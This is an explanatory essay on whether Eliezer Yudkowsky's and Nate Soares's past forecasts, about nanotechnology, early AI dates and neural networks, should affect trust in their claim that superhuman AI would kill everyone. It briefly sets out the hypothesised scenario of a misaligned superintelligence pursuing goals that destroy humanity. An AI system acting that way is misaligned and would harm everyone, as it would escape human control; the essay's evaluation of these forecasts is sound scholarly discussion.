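# The forecasting record of MIRI's leaders as evidence about whether to trust their AI catastrophe forecasts

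## Who the forecasters are and how their record came into dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. Both believe that if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Few people can check the reasoning behind that forecast, so many have looked instead at how earlier forecasts turned out, mostly Yudkowsky's, since his go back to the 1990s. Critics see a run of dramatic and overconfident predictions. Defenders answer that he took AI seriously long before nearly anyone else, and they point to a public bet on a mathematics contest.

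### MIRI and its leaders

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to build an advanced AI itself, but later turned to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. In its profile *Malo Bourgon*, the Institute for Security and Technology credits MIRI's research with helping to establish that field. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI recalled Soares's December 2020 verdict that its 2017 research push had "largely failed", and wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on.

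Soares worked at Microsoft and Google before he came to the field. He was MIRI's Executive Director until 2023, when he became President and Malo Bourgon took over as chief executive. In the same reshuffle, MIRI made Yudkowsky chair of the board because his views already carried a lot of weight in its strategy. In 2026 MIRI's *Team* page lists him only as co-founder. At the time of the reshuffle, the board was giving each of the three men a separate budget because they disagreed about which technical research looked promising. Not everyone on the staff shares Yudkowsky's and Soares's near-certainty of extinction, so it is safer to treat the forecast as theirs than as MIRI's.

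Most of the dispute concerns Yudkowsky. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, names him and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the people most responsible for developing and popularising worries about AI risk. Opponents single him out for a similar reason. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human labour, complained in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer but does have a central figure. Yudkowsky's age comes up often in these arguments. He was 46 when The New York Times profiled him in *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), so he was about twenty when he wrote the oldest forecasts in dispute.

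### The forecast itself

Yudkowsky stated this view most starkly in an essay usually called "Death with Dignity", posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 1 April 2022. The date and title were partly a joke, but he was sincere in putting humanity's chance of survival close to zero. He advised people to keep improving the odds without counting on success. Garfinkel summed up the view as a "virtually 100% chance" that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, kills everyone on Earth.

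Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) word the forecast more carefully in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if any group, anywhere, builds an artificial superintelligence (an AI that outdoes humans at everything) "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add that they do not mean this as hyperbole, but they also call the situation "not hopeless", since superintelligence does not exist yet and people can still prevent it.

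This claim is conditional, so Yudkowsky and Soares would not be wrong if governments banned superintelligence and everyone lived, or if someone built it by a quite different method. The claim also has no date, so the passage of time can't refute it. It would be refuted only if someone built a superintelligence with roughly current methods and people survived.

Yudkowsky gave the New York Times reporter a p(doom) of 99.5 per cent. The term is the usual shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A participant in the discussion under Garfinkel's post guessed that Yudkowsky's number was more like 99.99 per cent, which would lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe from one in 200 to one in 10,000. Other people who worry about AI give much lower values. Garfinkel put his at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage for this century. The blogger Scott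 Alexander has given an estimate of between one in five and one in three, according to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who is sceptical of all such forecasts and quotes the range in order to attack it (Pinker 2026, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*).

Most people in the dispute over the record agree that the risk of AI catastrophe is serious, but disagree about whether it is nearer to 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

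### Why anyone looks at the record

Judging the forecast directly is a lot of work. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book, identifies five premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to; it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect; every existing plan to prevent this will fail; nobody can soon build a superintelligence that lacks long-term goals of its own; and it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. The reviewer, who had argued with Yudkowsky for years, accepted the first premise but finished the book exactly as uncertain about the second as before, and a newcomer is unlikely to do better.

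Newcomers mostly defer, which means they move their beliefs towards another person's because that person holds them, independently of the arguments. Garfinkel considers this reasonable for people who have not yet studied the subject, since it is informative if someone they respect has thought about AI for years and expects catastrophe. But respected people disagree, so anyone who defers has to choose deference weights, which set how much influence each person's view gets. Past accuracy is an obvious guide, as it would be with a doctor whose diagnoses a patient cannot check. Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky has often warned against too much deference and has explained his reasoning at great length so that others can assess it.

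Some reviewers doubt that the record deserves the attention. The Argument's reviewer set aside everything about Yudkowsky as a person, arguing that only the truth of the claim matters. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) brings up his failed prediction about nanotechnology but concedes that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. Both points are fair, and the record matters less to readers who can check more of the argument. But neither point helps a reader who cannot assess the claim and still has to act on an estimate of the risk, such as a donor deciding whether to move nearly all the money for preventing pandemics into AI safety.

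### How the dispute unfolded

- November 2021: MIRI publishes long written conversations between Yudkowsky and other AI researchers, Paul Christiano among them, about how AI will progress.
- April 2022: "Death with Dignity" appears on LessWrong.
- June 2022: Garfinkel posts his criticism of Yudkowsky's record, soon after a forum user called Jotto published a similar one.
- July 2025: AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for secondary-school students. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).
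- September to December 2025: the book comes out on 16 September. The Guardian reviews it on 22 September and Lawfare on 5 December.
- 16 September 2026: Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, look back at how the book has aged.
- September to November 2026: Pinker and Alexander argue in public about AI doom in general, with little bearing on MIRI's record. Pinker's open letter dates from 26 September, the reply by Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, from 6 October, and the long essay by Pinker from 23 November.
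- 24 October 2026: Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores several groups of forecasters on 18 months of AI progress.

Todd found that superforecasters, along with the general public, had underestimated AI progress the most. Superforecasters have proven accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, so this finding makes it harder to decide whose AI forecasts to trust by looking at records alone.

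### How one outcome shifts trust

A track record is a person's past forecasts compared with what happened. One aspect of it is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. About 70 per cent of the events that a well-calibrated person calls 70 per cent likely will occur. Measuring calibration takes dozens of forecasts with numbers attached, and old essays seldom contain any. A person can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain as the forecast every morning will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

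With only a few events, it is easier to compare two forecasters. The likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave. Suppose Anna and Boris both forecast whether a new railway line will open by December, and Boris says 40 per cent. The table shows the likelihood ratio if Anna says 80 per cent and if she says 99 per cent.

| Anna's forecast | The line opens | The line does not open |
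|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 / 0.40 = 2 | 0.20 / 0.60 = 1/3 |
| 99% | 0.99 / 0.40 ≈ 2.5 | 0.01 / 0.60 = 1/60 |

In the first row, a reader who trusted the two equally beforehand should trust Anna twice as much as Boris if the line opens, and a third as much if it does not. Epistemic credit is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, so each doubling of one forecaster's weight relative to the other's is one bit. Anna therefore gains one bit in the good case and loses about 1.6 in the bad one. If she went up to 99 per cent, her possible gain would rise only to about 1.3 bits, while her possible loss would grow to 5.9. An extremely confident forecaster gains little extra credit when right and loses a great deal when wrong, which is one reason why critics of a 99.5 per cent forecast care so much about earlier overconfidence.

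The calculation requires each person to state a number in advance. If Boris had given none for the railway, there would be nothing to divide by. The calculation also assumes that skill at forecasting railways carries over to whatever Anna forecasts next, which is plausible for another railway but much less so for a new kind of surgery.

### Four things that people call predictions

Writers on both sides use "prediction" for statements of very different kinds, and only some of them fit this arithmetic.

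The plainest kind is a dated forecast, which names an outcome and a deadline, so anyone can check it once the deadline has passed. Garfinkel reports that in 2001 Yudkowsky apparently believed his own small team would build an AI that would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Judging how heavily the miss should count is harder, because "probably" might mean 55 per cent or 95 per cent.

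Yudkowsky recalls that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom "around the 50% range". No single outcome could show such a probability to be wrong. One can score it only against another person's probability or as part of a long series of forecasts. A figure recalled years later is also weaker evidence than one recorded at the time.

Public bets have fixed terms, a deadline and an opponent with a reason to enforce them. The best-known one here is between Yudkowsky and Christiano, on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The winner of a long-odds bet may have expected to lose it, because someone who stakes $1 to win $9 need only think the event more than 10 per cent likely.

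Other evidence consists of attitudes that a critic infers from old essays. Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky treated his early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive even though they had large gaps, and that he later relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which try to predict how an advanced AI will behave from theorems about rational choice. Whether Garfinkel is right depends on whether the arguments really were weak, which no event settles. He tells readers who find his criticisms of the early arguments unfair to disregard the example. He also warns that he is summarising some long works that he has not read in full, or has not read for over a year, and gives about a 50 per cent chance that he will want to correct something in the post.

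## The early predictions about nanotechnology and home-built AI

Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* because he thought "Death with Dignity" was changing people's minds through its author's standing, since it contained few new arguments. His own post mostly leaves the arguments about AI alone. It asks how far anyone should trust Yudkowsky in particular, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

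1. Yudkowsky has repeatedly made dramatic forecasts about technology and held them with great confidence.
2. Those forecasts failed, or now look much too confident.
3. They resemble his present forecast, in which a new technology kills everyone by default.
4. He has not visibly learned from the misses.
5. So his estimate of AI risk deserves no more weight than the estimate of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

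Garfinkel concludes that readers should stop giving Yudkowsky's views extra weight, but that Yudkowsky is still worth listening to.

He offers six examples and calls two fairly clear-cut: the prediction that nanotechnology would soon threaten extinction, and the prediction that Yudkowsky's own small team would build a superhuman AI. The other four are Yudkowsky's position in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, his confidence in the early arguments for AI risk, his use of coherence arguments, and his failure to acknowledge his mixed record. People who agree with Yudkowsky about AI will reject most of these, so the case depends largely on the two early predictions.

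### Nanotechnology "no later than 2010"

Yudkowsky used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that assemble products with atomic precision, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler made famous in the 1980s. Today the word also covers a lot of ordinary chemistry. The charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Drexler, and its *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes the mature form of Drexler's technology, which nobody has built, as programmable "nanofactories", desktop-sized or larger, that would run on common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

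Garfinkel quotes an essay that Yudkowsky last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty. Yudkowsky believed that Drexler was then giving a ballpark date of 2013 for nanotechnology, and wrote that his own guess "would be no later than 2010". He badly wanted the Singularity, the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, to come before nanotechnology, "given the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" of a technology that could destroy the planet. He thought civilisation could end up in only two stable states, superintelligence or extinction.

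*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a longer document from the same period, is more useful for judging the miss because it gives numbers. Yudkowsky gave a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 and a 65 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015, with 2012 as the midpoint. He added that recent breakthroughs and investments had moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. These forecasts assumed that research would continue at the same pace and that no superhuman AI would arrive first. Both assumptions seem close enough to what happened for the forecast to count.

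Yudkowsky had therefore given at most a 5 per cent chance that there would be no nanotechnology by 2020, which is what happened. Suppose a more cautious person in 2000 had given that outcome 60 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.60, or 1/12, so Yudkowsky scores much worse than the cautious person on this question, by about 3.6 bits.

Yudkowsky got his curve by interpolating between expert guesses and adjusting for later news. He cited the guess of Drexler, nanotechnology's best-known enthusiast, which a 1995 Wired article had given as 2015. Yudkowsky's midpoint was three to five years earlier. Much of the error came from believing the enthusiasts, and he added to it by choosing an even earlier date. He also hedged in the original documents, where he called 2010 a target date for building AI and wrote that it was "not the most likely date". He thought it equally possible that both technologies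 would develop at a more relaxed rate.

Yudkowsky was also less fatalistic about extinction than the phrase "extinction by default" suggests. He named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, mainly through war, but he spent several pages on what to do if it came first, including building survival stations in space and designing an AI in advance to run on the new hardware. To illustrate a calculation, he used a 30 per cent probability of nanotechnological war.

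The prediction had two parts. The first was that nanotechnology would arrive by about 2010, and it failed. The second, which had no date, was that humanity would probably destroy itself with nanotechnology unless superintelligence came first. That part has never been tested, because the nanotechnology has not arrived.

### A superhuman AI on a home-made cluster

The other clear case is the 2001 forecast of a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky's dates had been moving for years by then. In November 1996, in a mailing-list post called *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, he put the Singularity at about 2025, and the arithmetic is simple enough to check. He took the human brain to need 10^17 operations a second and the computers of the day to manage 10^12. That gap is a factor of 100,000, or about 16.6 doublings. At eighteen months per doubling, computers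 would catch up around 2021. He allowed another three years for computers to do the research and run away, which gives 2024. (In the same post he called these quick arguments "totally implausible", partly because he considered them too optimistic.)

On 1 January 2000, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) gave a target date of 2010, "assuming we get started soon". A year later Jim Fehlinger, another subscriber to the list, remarked that Yudkowsky's date seemed to have gone from 2035 to 2025 to 2008, and asked what he was counting on. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that the main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers wired together. He had also decided that the brain needs its enormous parallel power mostly because neurons are slow, at about 200 cycles a second.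 He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. By the 1996 arithmetic, that cut alone would bring the date forward by 15 to 20 years, from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and wrote the longest reply to Garfinkel, pointed out that the passage where Yudkowsky gives the 2005–2020 range contains the words "only a guess". Habryka read the range as more like a 70 per cent interval than a 90 per cent one, and did not think it crazy for someone in 2000 to expect human-level AI by 2020. If Habryka is right, the miss should count very little against Yudkowsky, since a 70 per cent interval should miss three times in ten.

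The exchange with Fehlinger makes that reading harder to accept. Yudkowsky called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" and told Fehlinger that he could rely on the Singularity having happened by then. He also said that the range still went up to 2020, and advised Fehlinger not to count on escaping his mortgage. The tone is playful, and people on mailing lists exaggerate, but the remarks about 2025 are hard to reconcile with a remaining 30 per cent chance of later dates.

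Yudkowsky's 1996 extrapolation from computer speed has held up better than the date he gave after deciding that he knew how to build AI. So has another forecast in *The Plan to Singularity*, which put AI at 2020 if the world carried on as it was. Confidence in his own designs led him to predict an earlier date, which fits Garfinkel's charge that he tends to overestimate or overstate the quality of his insights into AI.

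Garfinkel also cites Flare, a programming language that the Singularity Institute planned in 2001, as evidence for that charge. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who defended Yudkowsky on most other points, remembered finding the premise of Flare ludicrous at the time and believed that almost no work ever went into it. Garfinkel's evidence on the design papers of those years is weaker. He admits that he had not read "Coding a Transhuman AI" or properly read its successor, and he judges them mainly by the lack of later work that builds on them.

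### How much the old forecast resembles the new one

Yudkowsky was young when he made his nanotechnology prediction, but Garfinkel still included it because he found it so similar to the current AI forecast. In both cases, Yudkowsky had thought a great deal about an emerging technology, belonged to the community that discussed it, and gave a far higher probability than nearly anyone else that it would soon end the human race.

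Others shared Yudkowsky's general worry. In *The End of the World*, a computer scientist responding to a well-known article by the software engineer Bill Joy wrote that self-improving AI and self-replicating nanotechnology posed a real threat, but he was optimistic about solutions and gave no dates. Yudkowsky stood out for how soon he expected the danger and how sure he was.

Yudkowsky now sees superhuman AI as a threat, but in 2000 he saw it as the rescue. "To win, we need to create an AI," he wrote, and he wanted to do it before nanotechnology was developed. A commenter under Garfinkel's post found a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligent AI should choose its own morality, and Nick Bostrom answered that a system could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. Yudkowsky later came to agree with Bostrom. This reversal on the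 most important question in his field suggests that he is willing to change his mind, but it is less reassuring that he was very confident both before and after it.

The 1999 prediction about nanotechnology was wrong about timing. The claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no date, and the book's critics mostly doubt that everyone would die if someone built superintelligent AI. The 1999 prediction also covered what nanotechnology would do once built, and nobody has tested that part. The miss is therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky was too sure about when a technology would arrive, but weaker evidence about his judgement of what it would do after that.

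The Guardian's reviewer also held the nanotechnology case against him, but still had to concede that he might be right about AI. An invented example shows why. Suppose a neighbour warns that every new bridge in town will collapse. You learn nothing from his warning about the next bridge, because he would have given it anyway. But his warning is also no reason to think the bridge is safer than you did before, and if an engineer is worried too, the neighbour's record is no reason to ignore the engineer.

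### Youth and disavowal

Habryka first objected to the two clear cases because they are so old. He compared them to somebody's school essays on communism, and noted that Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2002. On his personal website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat that writing as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel had mentioned both points in the post. He replied that twenty is not that young, that how people think at that age tends to predict how they think later, and that it is unclear when Yudkowsky gave up the belief about nanotechnology.

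Another commenter objected that disavowing a bad prediction does not remove it from anyone's record. A third thought that the passage of twenty years was a good reason to discount the misses, but that the disavowal was not, since everybody else could disavow their mistakes too. Habryka answered that it surely matters whether a forecaster says "I was unlucky and would predict the same again" or explains what went wrong.

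Disavowing a prediction doesn't change a forecaster's score. I think it can change what the score implies about their next forecast, but only if they have worked out what the mistake was and now do something differently.

Someone in the thread looked for a post in which Yudkowsky says what he learned from the nanotechnology scare or his early predicted dates for AI, and found none.

Habryka cited a later passage that he admitted was obscure, and read it as a confession that the young Yudkowsky had been really wrong and had known nothing about cognitive biases or about putting probability distributions on things. The claim about probability distributions does not fit the documents. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky already said that people should express beliefs in "curves and probabilities", and he supplied a curve for nanotechnology. That curve was too narrow and too early, which learning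 about probability distributions would not have fixed.

Garfinkel had a related complaint about the mistakes that Yudkowsky does discuss. As he remembered those writings, Yudkowsky explains why he took so long to start worrying about AI, and faults his plan to build one mainly for ignoring alignment. Transformer's *Book Review* gives the same account, in which Yudkowsky set out to build a general AI, realised that it might be deadly, and turned to safety. This version hardly addresses whether a handful of people could ever have built one. Garfinkel also quotes a recruiting post, which he places around 2005, in which Yudkowsky still thought that a very small team of brilliant people might succeed. If that date is right, the disavowal does not cover the post.

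Habryka has the stronger argument on the disputed examples. Yudkowsky still believes what he said about sudden AI progress and coherence arguments, so it would make little sense for him to apologise for it. Critics can argue that he is wrong, but the charge that he hasn't admitted his mistakes applies only to the two predictions from his youth.

### Other people's old forecasts

Habryka was also confident that he could find crazier opinions from the school years of every leading figure in effective altruism, the movement most readers of the post belonged to. He volunteered that at school he himself had believed that government surveillance would make the American economy collapse, and that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year.

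Garfinkel rejected the comparison. He thought Habryka's view of nuclear power was the sort a teenager picks up from other people, whereas Yudkowsky had reached an unusual view after long reflection, founded an organisation because of it, given it years of work, and talked about being the only person alive who could stop the disaster. To Garfinkel, this was very different from writing a bad school essay and showed much more about how Yudkowsky forms beliefs. One commenter thought better of someone who acts on a strange belief than of someone who holds it just as firmly and does nothing. That may be a fair judgement of character, but Yudkowsky's actions still support Garfinkel's point, because people seldom reorganise their lives around a belief unless they are confident in it.

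Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a stronger version of Habryka's point. He argued that most people without a mixed record have no record of making big claims, and called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone breaking new ground.

A fairer comparison than school essays would be someone who forecast the same thing at about the same time, such as Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of the Singularity. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, recalled saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he stood by those dates. His range covers 25 years and has about four left, whereas Yudkowsky's covered 15, heavily favoured the early years, and ended in 2020. Someone in the 1990s could therefore make a bold forecast about superhuman AI with much less risk of being wrong. But Vinge is only one person, and one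 could find contemporaries who did worse.

### Ten errors out of how many?

Garfinkel labelled his examples "cherry-picked" in a heading and said that a fuller survey would surely leave a better impression. He normally disapproves of cherry-picking, but made an exception because many readers already thought very highly of Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky often pointed to his own successes. Habryka disliked the post anyway and thought a title such as "against Yudkowsky on AI Risk estimates" would have been more honest.

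A list of errors can show that a forecasting record isn't spotless, but it can't give an error rate, because that requires the total number of forecasts and the list includes only the failures. Suppose a critic publishes ten wrong predictions by someone who always claims to be 90 per cent sure. The reader sees the same ten errors in both columns below.

| | Out of 12 forecasts | Out of 100 forecasts |
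|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 10 | 10 |
| Error rate | 83% | 10% |
| Errors to expect at 90% confidence | 1.2 | 10 |
| Chance of ten or more errors if the 90% is accurate | about 1 in 180 million | about 55% |

The first forecaster is hopeless and the second is perfectly calibrated. (The last row treats the forecasts as independent of one another.)

Even so, a selected sample can be informative when the forecasts are very confident and very rare. A calibrated person who is 95 per cent sure will be wrong once in 20 forecasts on average, so two misses among forty would be unremarkable. But nobody makes forty forecasts about which technology will transform or destroy the world, and when. If Yudkowsky was about 95 per cent sure both times, Garfinkel's selection alone can't easily explain the two misses.

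But the two misses are related, and I think they count as closer to one and a half than two. Yudkowsky told Fehlinger that he had moved his AI date up to 2008 partly because nanotechnology was advancing surprisingly fast. *The Plan to Singularity* set its 2010 target so that AI would arrive before nanotechnology. Both forecasts were made within the same two or three years and reflected the same view of the near future, in which everything was speeding up. If that view was wrong, both forecasts were likely to fail.

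The sample also leaves out whatever Yudkowsky got right, and Gwern's defence of him in the thread was largely about that. Gwern recalled that AI researchers in the 1990s commonly assumed a superhuman AI would automatically be friendly, and argued that the field of AI safety exists today because Yudkowsky disagreed. If it counts against him that researchers have moved away from his most extreme scenario, it should also count in his favour that they study the problem at all. The commenter who found the 1998 exchange with Bostrom replied that Yudkowsky had got some of the central ideas from Bostrom.

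Some candidates for the list cannot be counted as either successes or failures. One commenter wanted to add Yudkowsky's insistence in 2008 on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overconfident about it, but objected that this was not a matter of track record, because nothing had happened since 2008 to show who was right.

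### What Garfinkel took back

After the discussion, Garfinkel posted a long comment on what he had got right and wrong. His biggest concession was that he had done little to support his conclusion. He had offered two reasons for giving Yudkowsky extra weight, Yudkowsky's long study of the subject and his part in inventing the arguments, and had then asserted that the bad predictions at least cancelled them out. Garfinkel wrote that readers could fairly regard this central thesis as "importantly under-supported", and that he should either have defended it properly or presented the post as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

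He also said that a few years earlier he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had come away with the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career. He picked the first examples that came to mind. He then realised he could not show that these were Yudkowsky's main beliefs in each period, so he dropped that claim and called the sample cherry-picked.

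He would also have changed two of the disputed examples. In the one about sudden AI progress, he would have claimed only that very high confidence in it was unreasonable in the early and mid-2000s, when its supporters had not yet answered the obvious objections. He would have added caveats to the example about coherence arguments or left it out, because Habryka and the AI researcher Rohin Shah had shown him a more charitable reading.

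He stood by the rest, and still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He argued that wrongly believing everyone will soon die harms people's decisions and peace of mind, and that the community should discuss the records of its influential thinkers in public.

Garfinkel also answered the argument that Yudkowsky's achievements are a reason to trust him. He argued that the first person to take the laboratory-leak theory of Covid seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers know their subject, he said, but they get attached to their theories, and one way to be early is to believe things before the evidence is in. He also thought that Yudkowsky's influence should not count. If Yudkowsky had never published a word and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads, Garfinkel reasoned,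 Yudkowsky's beliefs would be just as reliable. A commenter replied that the decision to publish was itself evidence, because it showed that Yudkowsky had correctly judged which ideas mattered.

Habryka welcomed the comment but objected that it still included the phrase "at each stage of his career". He pointed out that the two most important examples both came from the same very early stage.

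## What Yudkowsky said about neural networks before they worked

In several essays from 2007 and 2008, Yudkowsky made fun of people who were excited about neural networks, the technology behind every leading AI system today. His youth doesn't excuse these essays, because he was in his late twenties and they fall outside the period he has disowned. Critics count this as a miss on perhaps the most important technical question in the field. Defenders answer that he never said neural networks would fail.

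A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. In 2008 a typical network had three layers and handled modest tasks such as reading handwritten digits. Deep learning, the training of networks with many more layers, had its first big successes a few years later.

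### The essays

In *Artificial Addition* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined people who add by instinct and have no idea how they do it. Their calculators look up answers in hand-typed tables, and experts argue about how to build better ones. One wants a machine that learns arithmetic by reading the Web, another thinks calculators need as much computing power as a brain, and a third recommends neural networks because "you can train them to do things without knowing how they do them". "And yet somehow the clever ideas never work," Yudkowsky wrote, and a few lines later, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." He thought all these people were avoiding the real work of finding out what addition is.

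Combined, those three suggestions nearly describe a modern chatbot, a neural network trained on text from the Web with an enormous amount of computing power. Yudkowsky did not consider combining them, and he gave no date or probability. He also mocked the pessimists in the story, who have philosophical proofs that no machine can really add. But the example he chose favoured his side, because anyone who knows the short, complete theory of arithmetic can build a machine that adds, and intelligence may have no such theory.

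In "The Outside the Box Box", an essay about originality also from 2007, Yudkowsky complained that people outside AI always propose neural networks when asked for a revolutionary idea. He wrote that the idea was thirty years old and had still not produced general intelligence. He was ridiculing people who mistake an old idea for a new one, and the essay contains no argument about what neural networks can or can't do.

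He explained himself at more length in "Logical or Connectionist AI?". Logical AI works with symbols and rules that people write by hand, and "connectionist" is an older word for neural networks. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, a LessWrong post revisiting the essay, dates it to 17 November 2008 and repeats a one-line summary, that the two approaches are "just two different designs out of many possible ones". Yudkowsky was arguing against the claim that neural networks must be the answer because logical AI had failed for decades. He wrote that no one can tell from ten thousand failures what will work. Neural networks had also gone 30 years without producing real AI, and he didn't think that fact alone supported any conclusion either.

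Yudkowsky even showed some admiration for backpropagation, the standard training method, which works backwards from the output to find how much each weight contributed to the error. He wrote that it turned out to "work well in real life on a wide class of tractable problems". He was much harsher about the usual kind of logical AI. He said it would never become generally intelligent, even on a computer as big as the moon, and he wrote nothing so categorical about neural networks.

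One remark in the essay has held up well. Researchers took 17 years to get from the perceptron, the one-layer network of 1957, to backpropagation, although the step looks obvious in hindsight. Yudkowsky concluded that people had "moldy jello in their skulls" if they put off working on AI safety because AI was 30 years away.

But in the comments, a reader using the name of Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, complained that neural networks could not learn some simple visual distinctions and that their supporters kept quiet about it. Yudkowsky said this would not surprise him much if true, and added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts."

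### Did he expect neural networks to fail?

The critics' case starts with that sentence, since someone who expected neural networks to lead to general intelligence would hardly have written it.

Yudkowsky already had this attitude in 1998. On 14 September that year, Emmanuel Charpentier, a mailing-list subscriber, argued that artificial networks were already so effective, given their simplicity, that one could predict memory, analogy, imagination and intuition emerging from them. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, replied that connectionism and symbolic AI were both "flat wrong", and that thought has to be programmed "BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK". Charpentier's guess looks far better today. The message comes from the period Yudkowsky has disowned, but it still makes his later remarks harder to treat as a passing mood.

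In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" (7 December 2008), Yudkowsky listed several proposals for building AI, including running the most advanced neural network algorithms on very powerful computers. He described them all as ways to convince yourself that you can build an AI without understanding how intelligence works. He accepted that copying a brain exactly or rerunning natural selection would eventually succeed, but he did not say the same about neural networks.

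A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, the LessWrong repost of that essay, objected, "You can build things you don't understand." The reader added that machine learning routinely did this, and that Yudkowsky was presenting a preference about research as a certainty. The objection was a good one, made before deep learning's largest successes, and events have supported it.

There is strong evidence that Yudkowsky doubted neural networks would reach general intelligence through training alone, but much weaker evidence that he thought it was impossible.

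### Did he only attack a bad argument for them?

Defenders say that critics confuse the conclusion with the reasoning. Someone can believe that neural networks will work and still think that most people who believe it have silly reasons.

In *Failure By Affective Analogy* (2008), Yudkowsky criticised people who praise a technique by comparing it with pleasant things. His example was the claim that neural networks are good because they are decentralised. In other essays that year, he disputed the analogy between neural networks and the brain. He wrote that a standard artificial network resembles biology about "as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim", and that sharing one feature with the brain doesn't guarantee sharing its intelligence. That last point is logically correct, since a network with the size and layout of a modern language model would not learn to write essays if it were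 trained only on chess.

He also wrote enthusiastically about a neural network. "Logical or Connectionist AI?" describes a robot that learned to run within about a minute, controlled by some twenty artificial neurons. Its builders had copied the neurons from careful studies of biology, and each had its own name and equation. He admired the network because its builders knew exactly how it worked, so the example helps his defenders less than they suppose. His favourite technique was the Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities on the links, whose correctness one can prove mathematically. In "What I Think, If Not Why", from December 2008, he called it an "archetypal example" of deep insight.

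The defence also leaves out a positive claim that Yudkowsky made several times, that building an intelligent machine requires understanding intelligence. As an analogy, he wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow magically fly. One critic on LessWrong answered with the Montgolfier brothers, who saw fabric float above a fire and built a working hot-air balloon while wrongly believing that the smoke lifted it.

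Another commenter defended the claim by pointing out that people don't really build today's networks. An automatic training procedure does, and it needs vast amounts of data and computing power because it has no understanding to work from. On this account, Yudkowsky was right to imply that working without understanding would take enormous resources. But readers in 2008 would hardly have taken "never work" to mean "work, given enough data and computing power". A fairer defence is that researchers did come to understand a good deal along the way. Just making the old networks bigger went badly, so they had to find designs that learned efficiently. But what they understood was how to train networks, which is a long way from the theory of intelligence that Yudkowsky had in mind.

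### Did he object because they were opaque?

Gwern, who had defended Yudkowsky under Garfinkel's post, gave a different account of the essays in a later discussion. He wrote that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work. Yudkowsky's main objection, according to Gwern, was that nobody could see how the networks reached their decisions, which would make them extremely hard to trust with great power.

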